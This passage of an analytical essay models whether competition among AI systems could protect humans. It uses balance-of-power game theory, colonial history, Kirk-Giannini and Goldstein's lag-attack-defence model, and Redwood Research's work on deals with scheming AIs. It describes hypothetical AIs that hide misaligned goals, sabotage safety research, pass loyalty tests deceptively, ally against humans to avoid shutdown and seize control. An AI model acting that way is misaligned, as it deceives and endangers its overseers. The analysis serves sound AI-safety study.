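Formal models describe more exactly when strong rivals will preserve a weak one. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modelled a small number of states that compete for resources by force, and counted a system as stable if no state disappears. Wagner found that systems of two to five states can be stable, that three is the most stable number in a well-defined sense, and that conflict of interest between the states contributes to stability.

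To see why conflict helps, suppose three states hold 300 units of resources between them, and any side with more than half wins. Two of them attack the third. If the victim concentrates its defence on one attacker, the other will absorb the victim's resources faster and get close to 150 units first. The attacker that has fallen behind now has to change sides, because an ally with more than 150 units could conquer it next. The victim survives with whatever it has left, which depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb resources and how quickly the other can redirect its forces. Wagner suggests that the American-Soviet quarrel over dividing Germany after 1945 may be an example.

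Suppose that the three actors hold 140, 140 and 20. Neither of the large ones can win alone, but either can win with the smallest, by 160 to 140. The smallest actor is therefore pivotal, meaning that it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Any two of the three can win together, so the smallest is as pivotal as the others. Diplomats recognised this position long before game theory. Schweller quotes an old motto for it: "the party to which I adhere getteth the upper hand".

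The two large actors could still attack the smallest together. If they split its 20 units evenly, each would hold 150 and neither could defeat the other. But if one of them seized 11, it would hold 151 and could conquer its partner. Each would have to trust the other not to do this during the war, so their distrust protects the smallest. Wagner finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. That could happen here, because two large actors that could bind themselves to an even split could safely destroy the third.

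The smallest actor can also survive by giving 10 units, half of its resources, to one of the large actors. The holdings then become 150, 140 and 10. The actor with 150 now has as much as an even split would have brought it, without a war. If it tried to take more, the other two would unite to stop it from passing half. It also has no reason to help the actor with 140, which lacks a majority, take the last 10.

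Wagner credits this idea to Powell and to the political scientist Emerson Niou, who suggested it independently. It works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise that attacker can make a counter-offer, and the victim and that attacker will prefer to join forces against the recipient.

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose added economic growth, preventive war, the costs of fighting and geography to the theory in their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*. They distinguished system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which holdings change only because some economies grow faster than others. In the basic theory, a pivotal state can always preserve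 its sovereignty, but it may have to surrender resources to do so.

A state that is not pivotal has no such protection. Suppose that four actors hold 100, 90, 90 and 20. Any two of the larger three can win without the smallest, and none of them can win with only its help, since the strongest such pair would hold 100 + 20 = 120. The smallest also can't protect itself by raising one rival to 150, because it has only 20 to give. If one rival seized all 20 units, that rival would hold at most 120, so the others would have little reason to intervene.

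The smallest actor has 20 units in every row of the table, but its position depends on how the others divide the remaining 280.

| Holdings | Winning coalition that needs the smallest actor | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| 140, 140, 20 | 140 + 20 | Yes |
| 145, 135, 20 | 145 + 20, or 135 + 20 | Yes |
| 160, 120, 20 | None, because 160 wins alone | No |
| 100, 90, 90, 20 | None, because any two larger actors win | No |
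| 70, 70, 70, 70, 20 | 70 + 70 + 20 | Yes |

With two strong actors, a weak third actor is pivotal only if the gap in strength between them is smaller than its own strength. With three equally strong actors, the weak actor would have to be as strong as each of them to be pivotal. With four equally strong actors, it is pivotal however weak it is. Adding rival AI systems would therefore not steadily improve a weak humanity's position, and going from two to three could make it worse.

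This sensitivity partly reflects the rule that the larger side always wins. In a real war the larger side is only more likely to win, so 20 units would always improve a partner's chances. An actor that no one strictly needs could still get something in return for its help, though probably less. In the models, strength can also be added up and transferred. Humans could transfer computing power or energy to an AI system, but they may have other advantages, such as legal authority or physical access to machines, that are hard to measure on the same scale.

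### Conquest by outsiders

European expansion offers a harsher test, because many local states faced several stronger powers that were also one another's rivals.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztec empire had surrounded and cut off from trade, first fought him and then joined him. In 1521 tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies fought beside roughly a thousand Spaniards in the siege that destroyed the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan.

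By Waltz's standard, Tlaxcala chose sensibly when it helped a small newcomer against the strongest power it knew. It was also close to pivotal, since Cortés could hardly have won without local armies. But Spain could keep sending ships and soldiers, while smallpox brought by the Europeans was devastating Mexico. After Tenochtitlan fell, Spain no longer needed Tlaxcala as much. Tlaxcala kept its local government and some privileges for centuries, more than most of its neighbours did, but it became a subject of the Spanish crown.

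Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés suffered from the same kind of power shift that ruins other deals. Tlaxcala's help was essential during the war against the Aztecs but worth little afterwards. It might have done better to preserve a balance between Cortés and the Aztecs, but it had good reason to hate the Aztecs and no way of knowing how strong Spain would become. Humans who helped one AI system defeat another could likewise find that their help was worth little once the conflict ended.

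The Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) confederacy in north-eastern America kept such a balance for much longer. In 1701 it made peace with France while maintaining its ties to the English, and for about half a century both empires courted it with gifts and trade. Then Britain conquered Canada, and in 1763 France gave up nearly all its territory on the mainland. France's defeat ended the confederacy's leverage. Even before 1763, British commanders had begun to cut back on gifts because their Native allies could no longer turn to France.

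In Africa, the European powers settled many of their rival claims by negotiation. Fourteen governments, none of them African, attended the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which set rules for claiming territory on the coast. Europeans controlled about a tenth of the continent in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914. Britain and France came close to war over the Sudanese town of Fashoda in 1898, but France withdrew, and the two governments agreed on a boundary the following year.

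The second worked example helps explain why European rivalry did so little for African states. No African army seemed likely to decide a war in Europe, and no single colony would give its owner control of the continent, so a government could let a rival take one territory and ask for another in return. Britain and France had fought much more in the eighteenth century, when they competed for local allies in India and North America, but most of the partition of Africa took place while the main European powers were at peace with one another. Weaker peoples had some leverage while the Europeans were fighting each other, and lost much of it once the Europeans preferred to settle.

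Some states did survive. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, partly with modern rifles from European suppliers. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. It ceded land to France several times between 1893 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, but remained independent. This looks very much like a weak state giving away resources to survive. Siam's survival was unusual, since Fazal found that buffer states between rivals were especially likely to disappear. Both empires seem to have valued a buffer more than they feared losing it.

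### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Humans build AI systems, choose much of their training and own the hardware they run on, so they begin with advantages that no colonised people had. Tlaxcala, for example, had no say in how Spain raised its soldiers. Humans may also be able to influence which AI systems exist and how evenly power is divided among those systems. In the models' terms, humans might start with most of the 300 units and have some control over who receives the rest.

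European states also had diplomats, common languages and laws, and a shared belief in their right to rule others, which made it easier to divide territory without fighting each other. AI systems from different developers might have less in common. They might equally have more, if similar training gave them similar goals or better ways of making binding agreements. The colonial record cannot settle this, but it shows that strong powers can be rivals and still make agreements at the expense of weaker ones.

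In another respect, the comparison may be too hopeful. Empires usually wanted the labour, taxes and trade of the people they conquered, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive and sometimes to leave local rulers in place. An AI system that could run its own factories and power stations might not need anything from humans. If humans lost to such a system, they could lose their lives as well as their sovereignty.

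Disease also makes the American cases hard to interpret. Epidemics weakened local societies far more quickly than Spanish or English soldiers could have alone, so these cases are weaker evidence about coalitions than they first appear. African states faced no comparable collapse, but most still lost their independence.

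## Whether rival AI systems of comparable strength would exist

The Haudenosaunee had leverage while France and Britain were both strong in North America, and lost it once only Britain was left. Humans who hoped to benefit from rivalry between AI systems would likewise need at least two powerful ones. The outcome would have to be multipolar, with several AI systems of comparable strength shaping the future, rather than unipolar, with one dominant system shaping it.

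In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely each outcome is. They consider AI systems that have general intelligence, plan strategically and seek power. They assume such a system would improve itself if it could, so any that survived would eventually become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans.

### The lag-attack-defence model

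In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, two AI systems begin to develop at different times, and the lag is how much later the second one starts. The leader wants to disable its rival before the rival can interfere with its plans, and the rival wants to protect itself before that happens. The takeoff time is how long a system needs before it can act freely and prepare an attack or a defence, and they assume it is the same for both systems. The attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and the defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

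The leader can attack once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The rival is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. The takeoff time appears in both sums, so it cancels out. The leader disables its rival, and the outcome is unipolar, if

attack time < lag + defence time.

A rival that takes as long to prepare its defence as the leader takes to prepare its attack still loses, because it started later. It survives only if its preparation is shorter than the leader's by more than the lag between their starts.

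Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat each one as normally distributed. In one case the lag averages 60 units (days, for example), the attack time 6 and the defence time 3. The margin by which the lag and defence time together exceed the attack time averages 57, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader is almost certain to dominate. In the other case the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3. The margin then averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the leader has about a 0.3% chance of dominating.

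The result changes quickly between these extremes. The table keeps everything in the second case the same except the average lag.

| Average lag | Chance that the leader dominates |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 21 | 8% |
| 27 | 50% |
| 33 | 92% |
| 39 | 99.7% |

A short attack time has the same effect as a long lag. With the lag still at 15, cutting the average attack time from 30 to 6 would raise the leader's chance from 0.3% to 99.7%. These probabilities are so extreme partly because the standard deviations are small, and greater uncertainty about the inputs would make them less extreme.

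Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case for expecting dominance. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In one of their examples, someone expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long as the attack time. They assign this person a 0.91 probability that the lag exceeds the attack time and a further 0.01 probability that only the defence time does, so the leader dominates with a probability of at least 0.92. This is a minimum because the lag and the defence time can add up to more than the attack time even when neither exceeds it alone.

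They draw on cybersecurity to argue that defence may be slow. Suppose a system has many flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the resources to find only one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely. They also cite Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argue that the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more, because a defender that has repaired nearly every flaw leaves the attacker little to exploit.

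The leader's chances also depend on how long attack and defence take. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the rival lags by 51, the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days, and the rival would be ready after 126. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this example to support limiting the resources available to AI systems. Conversely, anything that speeds up attack and defence by the same proportion but leaves the lag unchanged helps the leader. In the case where the leader had a 0.3% chance, halving both times would give an attack time of 15 against a combined lag and defence time of 16.5, and the leader would be more likely than not to win.

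### Which assumptions matter

The basic model has eight assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four in detail and discuss the others briefly.

| Assumption | What could change without it |
|---|---|
| The leader never defends and the rival never attacks | Very little, in their view |
| Both act as soon as they can | The leader may hold back if failure would be costly |
| Both know which of them is ahead | A system that is unsure has more reason to defend |
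| There are only two AI systems | To dominate, the leader must defeat every rival |
| Attacks always beat an unfinished defence and never beat a finished one | Relative strength affects who wins |
| There is only one round | A leader that fails could try again |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | The leader may expect its attack to prompt a defence |
| Bargaining cannot prevent conflict | Both may survive if they have enough to gain from trade |

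The prediction of dominance depends heavily on the leader wanting to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1, peace at 0.8 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 80%. If it instead values a failed attack at 0.75, any chance above 20% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Other AI systems could impose one by refusing to trade with a failed attacker, and the penalty would probably be larger if there were more of them.

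More rivals also make complete victory harder. A leader with a 90% chance against each of five rivals has only a 59% chance of defeating all five, if the chances are independent. The chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software with the same flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see varied designs as some protection against shared flaws, but add that variety could make it harder to align all the systems by the same method.

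They use Fearon's explanations for war to defend the assumption about bargaining. The two systems would have private information, and the leading system could win concessions and still attack afterwards, from a stronger position. The assumption also leads them to make the unusual recommendation of limiting what AI systems know about one another's capabilities, because an uncertain leader is less likely to attack. In the bargaining model, private information can cause a war by preventing a deal, and they acknowledge that their advice depends on no deal being possible.

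The assumption about finished defences favours the rival. In the case with a 0.3% chance of dominance, the rival's defence has to hold permanently, however strong the leader becomes. If the leader could try again after growing stronger, surviving the first attack might only delay the rival's defeat.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model suits a conflict between AI systems and humans, because humans have no takeoff or lag and would probably fight something closer to a conventional war. The model can therefore help estimate whether a second AI system would survive, but not whether humans would.

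### Whether several AI systems would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that humans would be safer with several AI systems. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humans have roughly a 10% chance of being safe. If many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition of misaligned systems, as small states sometimes do.

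If each AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With fifty systems, it is over 99%. But if every developer relied on the same flawed training method, all the systems could be misaligned, and having more of them would hardly help.

An aligned minority might also be too weak to protect anyone. With 10% of all strength, it would have little leverage unless it was pivotal. One system in ten might not even have a tenth of the strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the constraints that keep a system aligned also make it slightly less capable. Aligned systems might then develop later or defend themselves more slowly, so a leader could eliminate them first.

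Humans could also die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise this objection and accept that, if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to take a single chance on one dominant system. For example, humans might have a 40% chance of surviving the arrival of several AI systems, compared with 10% for one, but then face a 3% risk each year of a war that killed everyone. After 46 years, their overall chance of survival would have fallen below 10%. The preference for a multipolar outcome therefore depends on how often AI systems would fight, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open.

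They are also cautious about encouraging more companies to build such systems. More developers would probably shorten the lags, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to detect and disable it.

### The case for a single dominant system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they find it plausible that one system would make a breakthrough, use its head start to suppress its competitors and take control of the world. In the lag-attack-defence model, such a breakthrough would correspond to a long lag. Several AI systems might instead merge, or build a joint successor that pursues a combination of their goals.

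Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether a single system will emerge is "a hard call", and their main point is that a plan for human safety shouldn't depend on several AI systems competing. They also count AI systems by their goals, so they treat any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as a single AI, much as Salib and Goldstein treat coordinated copies as one decision-maker. By this standard, ten leading models from ten companies might amount to fewer than ten rivals.

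They disagree with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein more about whether a second AI system would help humans than about whether it would survive. They think two systems could respect each other's property while taking everything humans own, because humans would be too weak to resist. A multipolar outcome would then make little difference to humans.

### How close developers are today

Researchers have measured how far current AI products lag behind one another, but none has measured how quickly AI systems able to eliminate one another could attack or defend. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (2026), Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between that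 time and June 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days.

These figures are for individual models, and one company can hold the lead with successive models. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98 days. OpenAI stayed ahead for at least 194 days, about four times the median for a single model.

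Differences in score can also be converted into rough time lags. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. The table applies that rate to several developers' scores, using data to June 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
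| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.5 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |

The scores are uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, which is more than nine months of progress at the same rate. The order of the lower four developers could easily be wrong, but OpenAI and Anthropic appear very close.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models indicates how soon many other actors might obtain similar capabilities. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, counting an open model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model had to score higher. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months. Epoch AI also found that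 Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Tests of hacking ability are closer to the kind of conflict that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have in mind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the overall gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

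Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. These results come from a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These lags are short by the standards of most industries, but they may not be short enough to protect a rival. A rival seven weeks behind would survive only if its defence took at least seven weeks less to prepare than the leader's attack, and a rival six months behind would need a difference of at least six months. If an attack took only days, even Anthropic's apparent lag of one week could be too long.

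### Why these lags may not last

Comparisons of released products can miss the strongest systems. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Two companies could therefore appear equal while one had a much stronger system in private use. Some trailing developers may also depend on access to the leader's products. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, may help explain Kimi K3's results. If the leader kept its best model private, competitors could not train on its outputs.

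AI systems that speed up AI research could make the same lag more dangerous. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a crossover point, beyond which the AI mainly drives its own improvement, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A competitor follows six months behind. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the competitor reaches the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive advantage, even though the lag is still six months.

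In the basic lag-attack-defence model, the leader would gain nothing from this, because only the times matter and a finished defence works against any attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom on those grounds, but they accept that the conclusion would change if the chance of winning depended on relative strength. One formula they suggest for that chance is

C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ),

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the rival spend on the conflict, and m determines how much an advantage counts.

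Suppose m is 2 and the rival is two months behind. If each side's computing power doubles every year, the leader has about 1.12 times as much as the rival and a 56% chance of winning. If it doubles every month, the leader has four times as much and a 94% chance. Computing power is unlikely to double that fast, but more efficient software could have a similar effect.

The lag could also grow if the leader used its best AI system for research while its competitors had only weaker ones. But Bostrom discusses a possible "headwind" that slows the leader. Followers can copy methods that the leader had to discover, hire its staff or buy access to its products.

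Faster progress has not yet produced longer leads. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, yet GPT-4's lead of almost a year came in the slower period. Progress sped up at roughly the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived, and several companies soon had their own. A private AI system that improved its developer's research might be harder to copy than reasoning models were.

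There are early signs that AI is speeding up some of this work. Epoch AI found that collaborators on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. But this is one software project, and writing code is only part of AI research. Competitors also have programming agents, so OpenAI's work could speed up without increasing its lead.

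## When a second AI system would side with humans

A second AI system could survive the leader's first attack and still have no reason to help humans. Suppose the leader, A, and the second system, B, are both misaligned, and A is about to fight humans for a pot worth 1. B can join A, join humans or stay out.

### The price of B's help

The value to B of joining a side is the chance the side wins, times the share it promises B, times the chance it keeps the promise. The numbers in this section are illustrations, not forecasts.

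Suppose A promises B half the pot, and B thinks there is a 0.5 chance that A would keep its word and a 0.8 chance that humans would keep theirs. B would win with probability 0.5 if it sided with A and 0.9 if it sided with humans. A's offer is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the pot to B, and a promise of share s from humans is worth 0.9 × s × 0.8 = 0.72s. Humans therefore have to promise at least 0.125 / 0.72, or about 17% of the pot, to match A's offer.

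If B would instead win half the time with humans and nine times in ten with A, then A's offer is worth 0.225 and humans' offer is worth 0.4s. The share humans must offer B rises to 56%, because humans now contribute less to a victory and B has a better alternative. If B's trust in A is also only 0.2, that share falls to 22.5%.

There is a limit to how much humans should offer B. If A and B together would win half the time, humans would win the other half without B's help, so no deal is worth 0.5 to them. With B's help they would win with probability 0.9 and keep 1 − s of the pot, so they gain from any deal that gives B less than 44% of it. The table applies the same reasoning to each set of odds and assumes that humans would actually give B the agreed share.

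| B wins with humans | B wins with A | B's trust in A | Least humans must offer | Most they should offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 56% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 22.5% | 80% |

When humans are in a weaker position, they have to offer an AI more to get a deal, but they also have more reason to offer it. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly says that the most humans should offer depends on how much an AI's help would reduce the risk of a takeover, and on whether they could make a deal with another AI instead.

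A could respond with a better offer, and an AI system that doesn't intend to keep its promise can promise anything. If humans are the stronger partner, they can still win the bidding, because they could match even a promise of the whole pot by offering B 35%. If A is the stronger partner and B's trust in it is 0.5, a promise of 80% from A would force humans to offer 90%, which is more than B's help is worth to them. With B's trust at 0.2, humans could match a promise of the whole pot by offering 45%.

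So much depends on how far B trusts A. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AI systems could bargain their way out of a conflict, but they make an exception for systems that developers have designed to tell each other the truth and keep their bargains. AI systems might also find ways of verifying each other's intentions that humans lack, in which case humans would have to offer B more to side with them.

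B's option of staying out sets a minimum on what humans must offer it. Suppose B already controls resources equal to 20% of the pot, would risk them by joining either side, and has a 0.75 chance of keeping them if it stays out. Staying out is then worth 0.15 of the pot. If humans are the stronger partner, they have to offer 21% instead of 17%. If A is stronger but B trusts it only at 0.2, humans have to offer 37.5% instead of 22.5%. B's distrust of A makes joining humans more attractive compared with joining A, but not compared with staying out.

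### Humans as one more possible partner

A misaligned AI system B has no more use for system A's goals than for human ones. When three actors have unrelated goals, any two of them could form an alliance. Yudkowsky and Soares think two AI systems could unite against humans, but the fact that A and B are both machines is not enough to make that the most likely alliance.

However, two AI systems with unrelated goals can both gain by removing humans first and then tossing a coin to decide which of them gets everything. Suppose both expect humans to switch them off eventually, and a joint attack would succeed half the time. Each system would then have a 25% chance of getting everything, when otherwise it would get nothing. They would unite against humans because of the threat of shutdown, not because of any similarity between the two systems.

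Humans can weaken this motive by treating B differently from A. When humans are the stronger partner, an offer of 35% would match B's 25% chance. Any such offer has to include B's survival, since a share of the pot is worth little to B if it expects humans to switch it off. If humans had a policy of shutting down every misaligned system on discovery, they would have nothing to offer B.

Redwood Research considers a version of the choice in which B and A don't exist at the same time. B is an early "schemer", a misaligned AI that hides its goals while it waits for a chance to pursue them. It has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it expects its developer to replace it with a more capable system, A. B can help humans contain A, or it can quietly sabotage safety research in the hope that A will reward it. Redwood Research calls this a kind of coalitional game,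 in which humans have a large advantage because they already exist and can negotiate.

B might still benefit from A's victory without an agreement, but each way this could happen has a weakness. A might turn out to have the same goals as B, though this is unlikely if training can produce many different goals, and shared goals would not help an AI that cares mainly about itself. A might reward B out of gratitude or policy, but B cannot get a promise in advance. Or B might interfere with A's training to give A B's goals. B would have to do this in secret, and B's developers, who had more freedom to experiment, had already failed to give B the goals they wanted.

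Redwood Research compares B to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, and notes that such traitors have a mixed record. It adds that humans may be in a better position than the city, because a city may have too many potential traitors to pay them all, while a developer may need to pay only one or a few AI systems.

However, A could have some influence before it exists. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers AI systems with modest wants, such as a high score in training. Humans could satisfy these wants with few resources, but so could anyone else. If such a system expected humans to lose control, it might act now to please whoever would hand out rewards and punishments later.

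Humans may also be less credible than a trust of 0.8 implies. A developer can train false beliefs into an AI or feed it false information, so an AI has to consider that any offer it receives may be a test. If B admitted to being misaligned and the offer was fake, the developer might retrain it and give it nothing. If B's trust in humans were 0.4, the share of the pot they would have to offer it would double, from 17% to 35% when humans are the stronger partner and from 56% to 112% when A is stronger. In the second case, even the whole pot would not be enough unless someone else could guarantee the humans' promise.

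### Whether B should expect to be next

If AI system A defeats humans, it may next attack a second system, B. B would therefore have a reason to keep humans in the contest as a buffer, even if it cared nothing about them and they had promised it nothing.

Suppose that AI system A has strength 2, while a second AI system, B, and humans each have strength 1. They fight until one is left, and each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength squared divided by the sum of both sides' squared strengths. If B joins A, they beat humans with probability 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9. B then beats A with probability 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, so its overall chance of being the last one left is 0.18. If B joins humans, they beat A half the time, and B then beats humans half the time, for an overall chance of 0.25.

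The table adds the option of staying out. It also distinguishes conflicts that leave the winner no stronger from those in which the winner takes over the loser's strength. Partners divide what they take in proportion to their strength.

| B's choice | B's overall chance if winners gain no strength | B's overall chance if winners take over the loser's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Join A | 18% | 18% |
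| Join humans | 25% | 25% |
| Stay out | 26% | 10% |

When A is twice as strong as B, joining A is a poor choice for B, but helping humans isn't necessarily the best one. If the winner gains no strength from victory, B does slightly better by letting A and humans fight first. Helping humans is clearly best only if A would gain strength by defeating them, for instance by taking over their data centres and power stations.

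Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study a similar contest among three agents who share the spoils of office in an authoritarian state according to their power. They find that two agents may fight while the third stays out, or may unite against the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards, so the prospect of being next does not always prevent a coalition.

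An AI system, B, may join another system, A, against humans even if B knows that A will attack it afterwards. Suppose that A, B and humans each have strength 1 and a third of the pot. A and B together would beat humans with probability 0.8, and each would then have an even chance of beating the other. Each system would therefore have a 40% chance of winning the whole pot, which is worth more than a certain third if fighting wastes nothing and neither system minds the risk.

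The expected betrayal matters more when war is destructive. If each fight destroyed 10% of the pot and the two AI systems could trust each other to share, joining A would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 to B. If they expected to fight each other afterwards, it would be worth 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324, slightly less than the third that B already has. Distrust between the AI systems would then protect humans, but only because the second fight would destroy enough of the pot to make joining A the worse option for B.

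B might also think that A's treatment of humans is little evidence of how A would treat another AI. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that people defend one another's property partly because they could lose their own next, but may not feel threatened when someone seizes an AI's property, because humans and AIs are so easy to tell apart. AI systems could make the same distinction and not feel threatened when another AI mistreats humans.

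The line would be a weak protection for B, though. A would attack humans because they use resources that A wants and might interfere with its plans. Both reasons apply to B, and a capable AI system could interfere more effectively than humans. The line would protect B only if A had another reason to respect it, such as other AI systems that would punish A for crossing it.

### The danger from the ally itself

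An AI system strong enough to defeat A may also be strong enough to defeat humans afterwards. If A's strength is still 2 and humans' is still 1, humans without an ally beat A 20% of the time. The table shows how an alliance with B changes humans' chance of surviving at different levels of B's strength, both if B stays loyal and if it attacks humans once A is gone.

| B's strength | Humans' chance if B stays loyal | Humans' chance if B attacks them afterwards |
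|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 29% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 69% | 14% |

A second AI system that is loyal to humans is more useful to them the stronger it is, but one that will turn on them is most useful when it is about half as strong as they are. If it is more than about 1.4 times as strong as they are, humans would be safer facing the first AI system if the second did not exist.

A strong B may also side with humans because it plans to attack them later. With strength 2, B has a 55% chance of ending up with everything if it joins humans and later attacks them, compared with 47% if it joins A and later attacks A. The chance is higher with humans because they are easier to beat than A. Humans therefore can't treat B's decision to join them as evidence of goodwill.

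Paying B can create the same danger more slowly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they give it. An ambitious AI would value money or computing power it could use freely, but these payments are also the most likely to help it attempt a takeover. An AI with limited, short-term wants can accept safer payments.

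Redwood Research suggests paying through a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The developer would donate money earmarked for the AI, and the foundation would invest most of it until the transition to advanced AI was over and people could investigate whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. B would then have a stake in humans remaining in control, but it would have to rely on their promise for longer. If the delay lowered its trust in them from 0.8 to 0.5, the price would rise from 17% to 28%.

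A deal also moves influence from A to B, so it matters what B wants. *A taxonomy* gives the example of an early AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over other digital minds. Humans might reasonably refuse to empower such a system and take their chances with its successor. The essay suggests that early AI systems will tend to have the more human-like values, since current ones seem fairly decent, but that people probably won't know enough about either system's values for this to settle the matter.

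### What an aligned B would change

An aligned B would want humans to win, so it would help them without needing a share of what is at stake or a reason to trust their promises. Humans could also welcome its strength. But they would find it hard to know that B is aligned, because a misaligned B that hoped to gain from their trust would behave the same way until it had something to gain by stopping.

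Suppose that 10% of AI systems are aligned, and that every aligned system passes a loyalty test. If half of the misaligned ones also pass, a system that passes has only an 18% chance of being aligned. The test would have to catch eight out of nine misaligned systems to raise that chance to 50%. Schemers are hard to catch this way. The one in Redwood Research's scenario usually does what its developer asks and sabotages work mainly where humans find it hard to check.

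Humans in a weak position can rationally accept an ally that they would be right to refuse in a strong one, because they need less confidence in its loyalty. Suppose humans are the stronger partner and would win half the time without B. If they must give up 17% for B's help, and their chance of winning falls to 10% if B is secretly working for A, they should rely on B only if they are at least 62% sure of its loyalty. If A is the stronger partner, humans would win only 10% of the time without B. They then need to be only about 30% sure, even if they must give up 56% and their chance of winning falls to 5% if B betrays them.

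Some kinds of help don't require loyalty. If B shows that it can hide its reasoning from a monitor, or reveals a security flaw, humans can check this immediately. They cannot check a promise to side with them in a future conflict, and they may learn only years later whether B did its best on safety research. *A taxonomy* is therefore most optimistic about buying evidence of misalignment, and more doubtful about paying an AI not to attempt a takeover.

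An agreement with B might also not hold across all its copies. Present-day AI systems can behave as though they had different goals in different contexts, and when one instance agrees to a deal, the others do not remember it by default. Redwood Research proposes training B on documents about the deal so that every instance knows of it, but considers it unclear how well this would work. An instance that knows of the deal could also still break it.

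### When an AI ally would be available, affordable and safe

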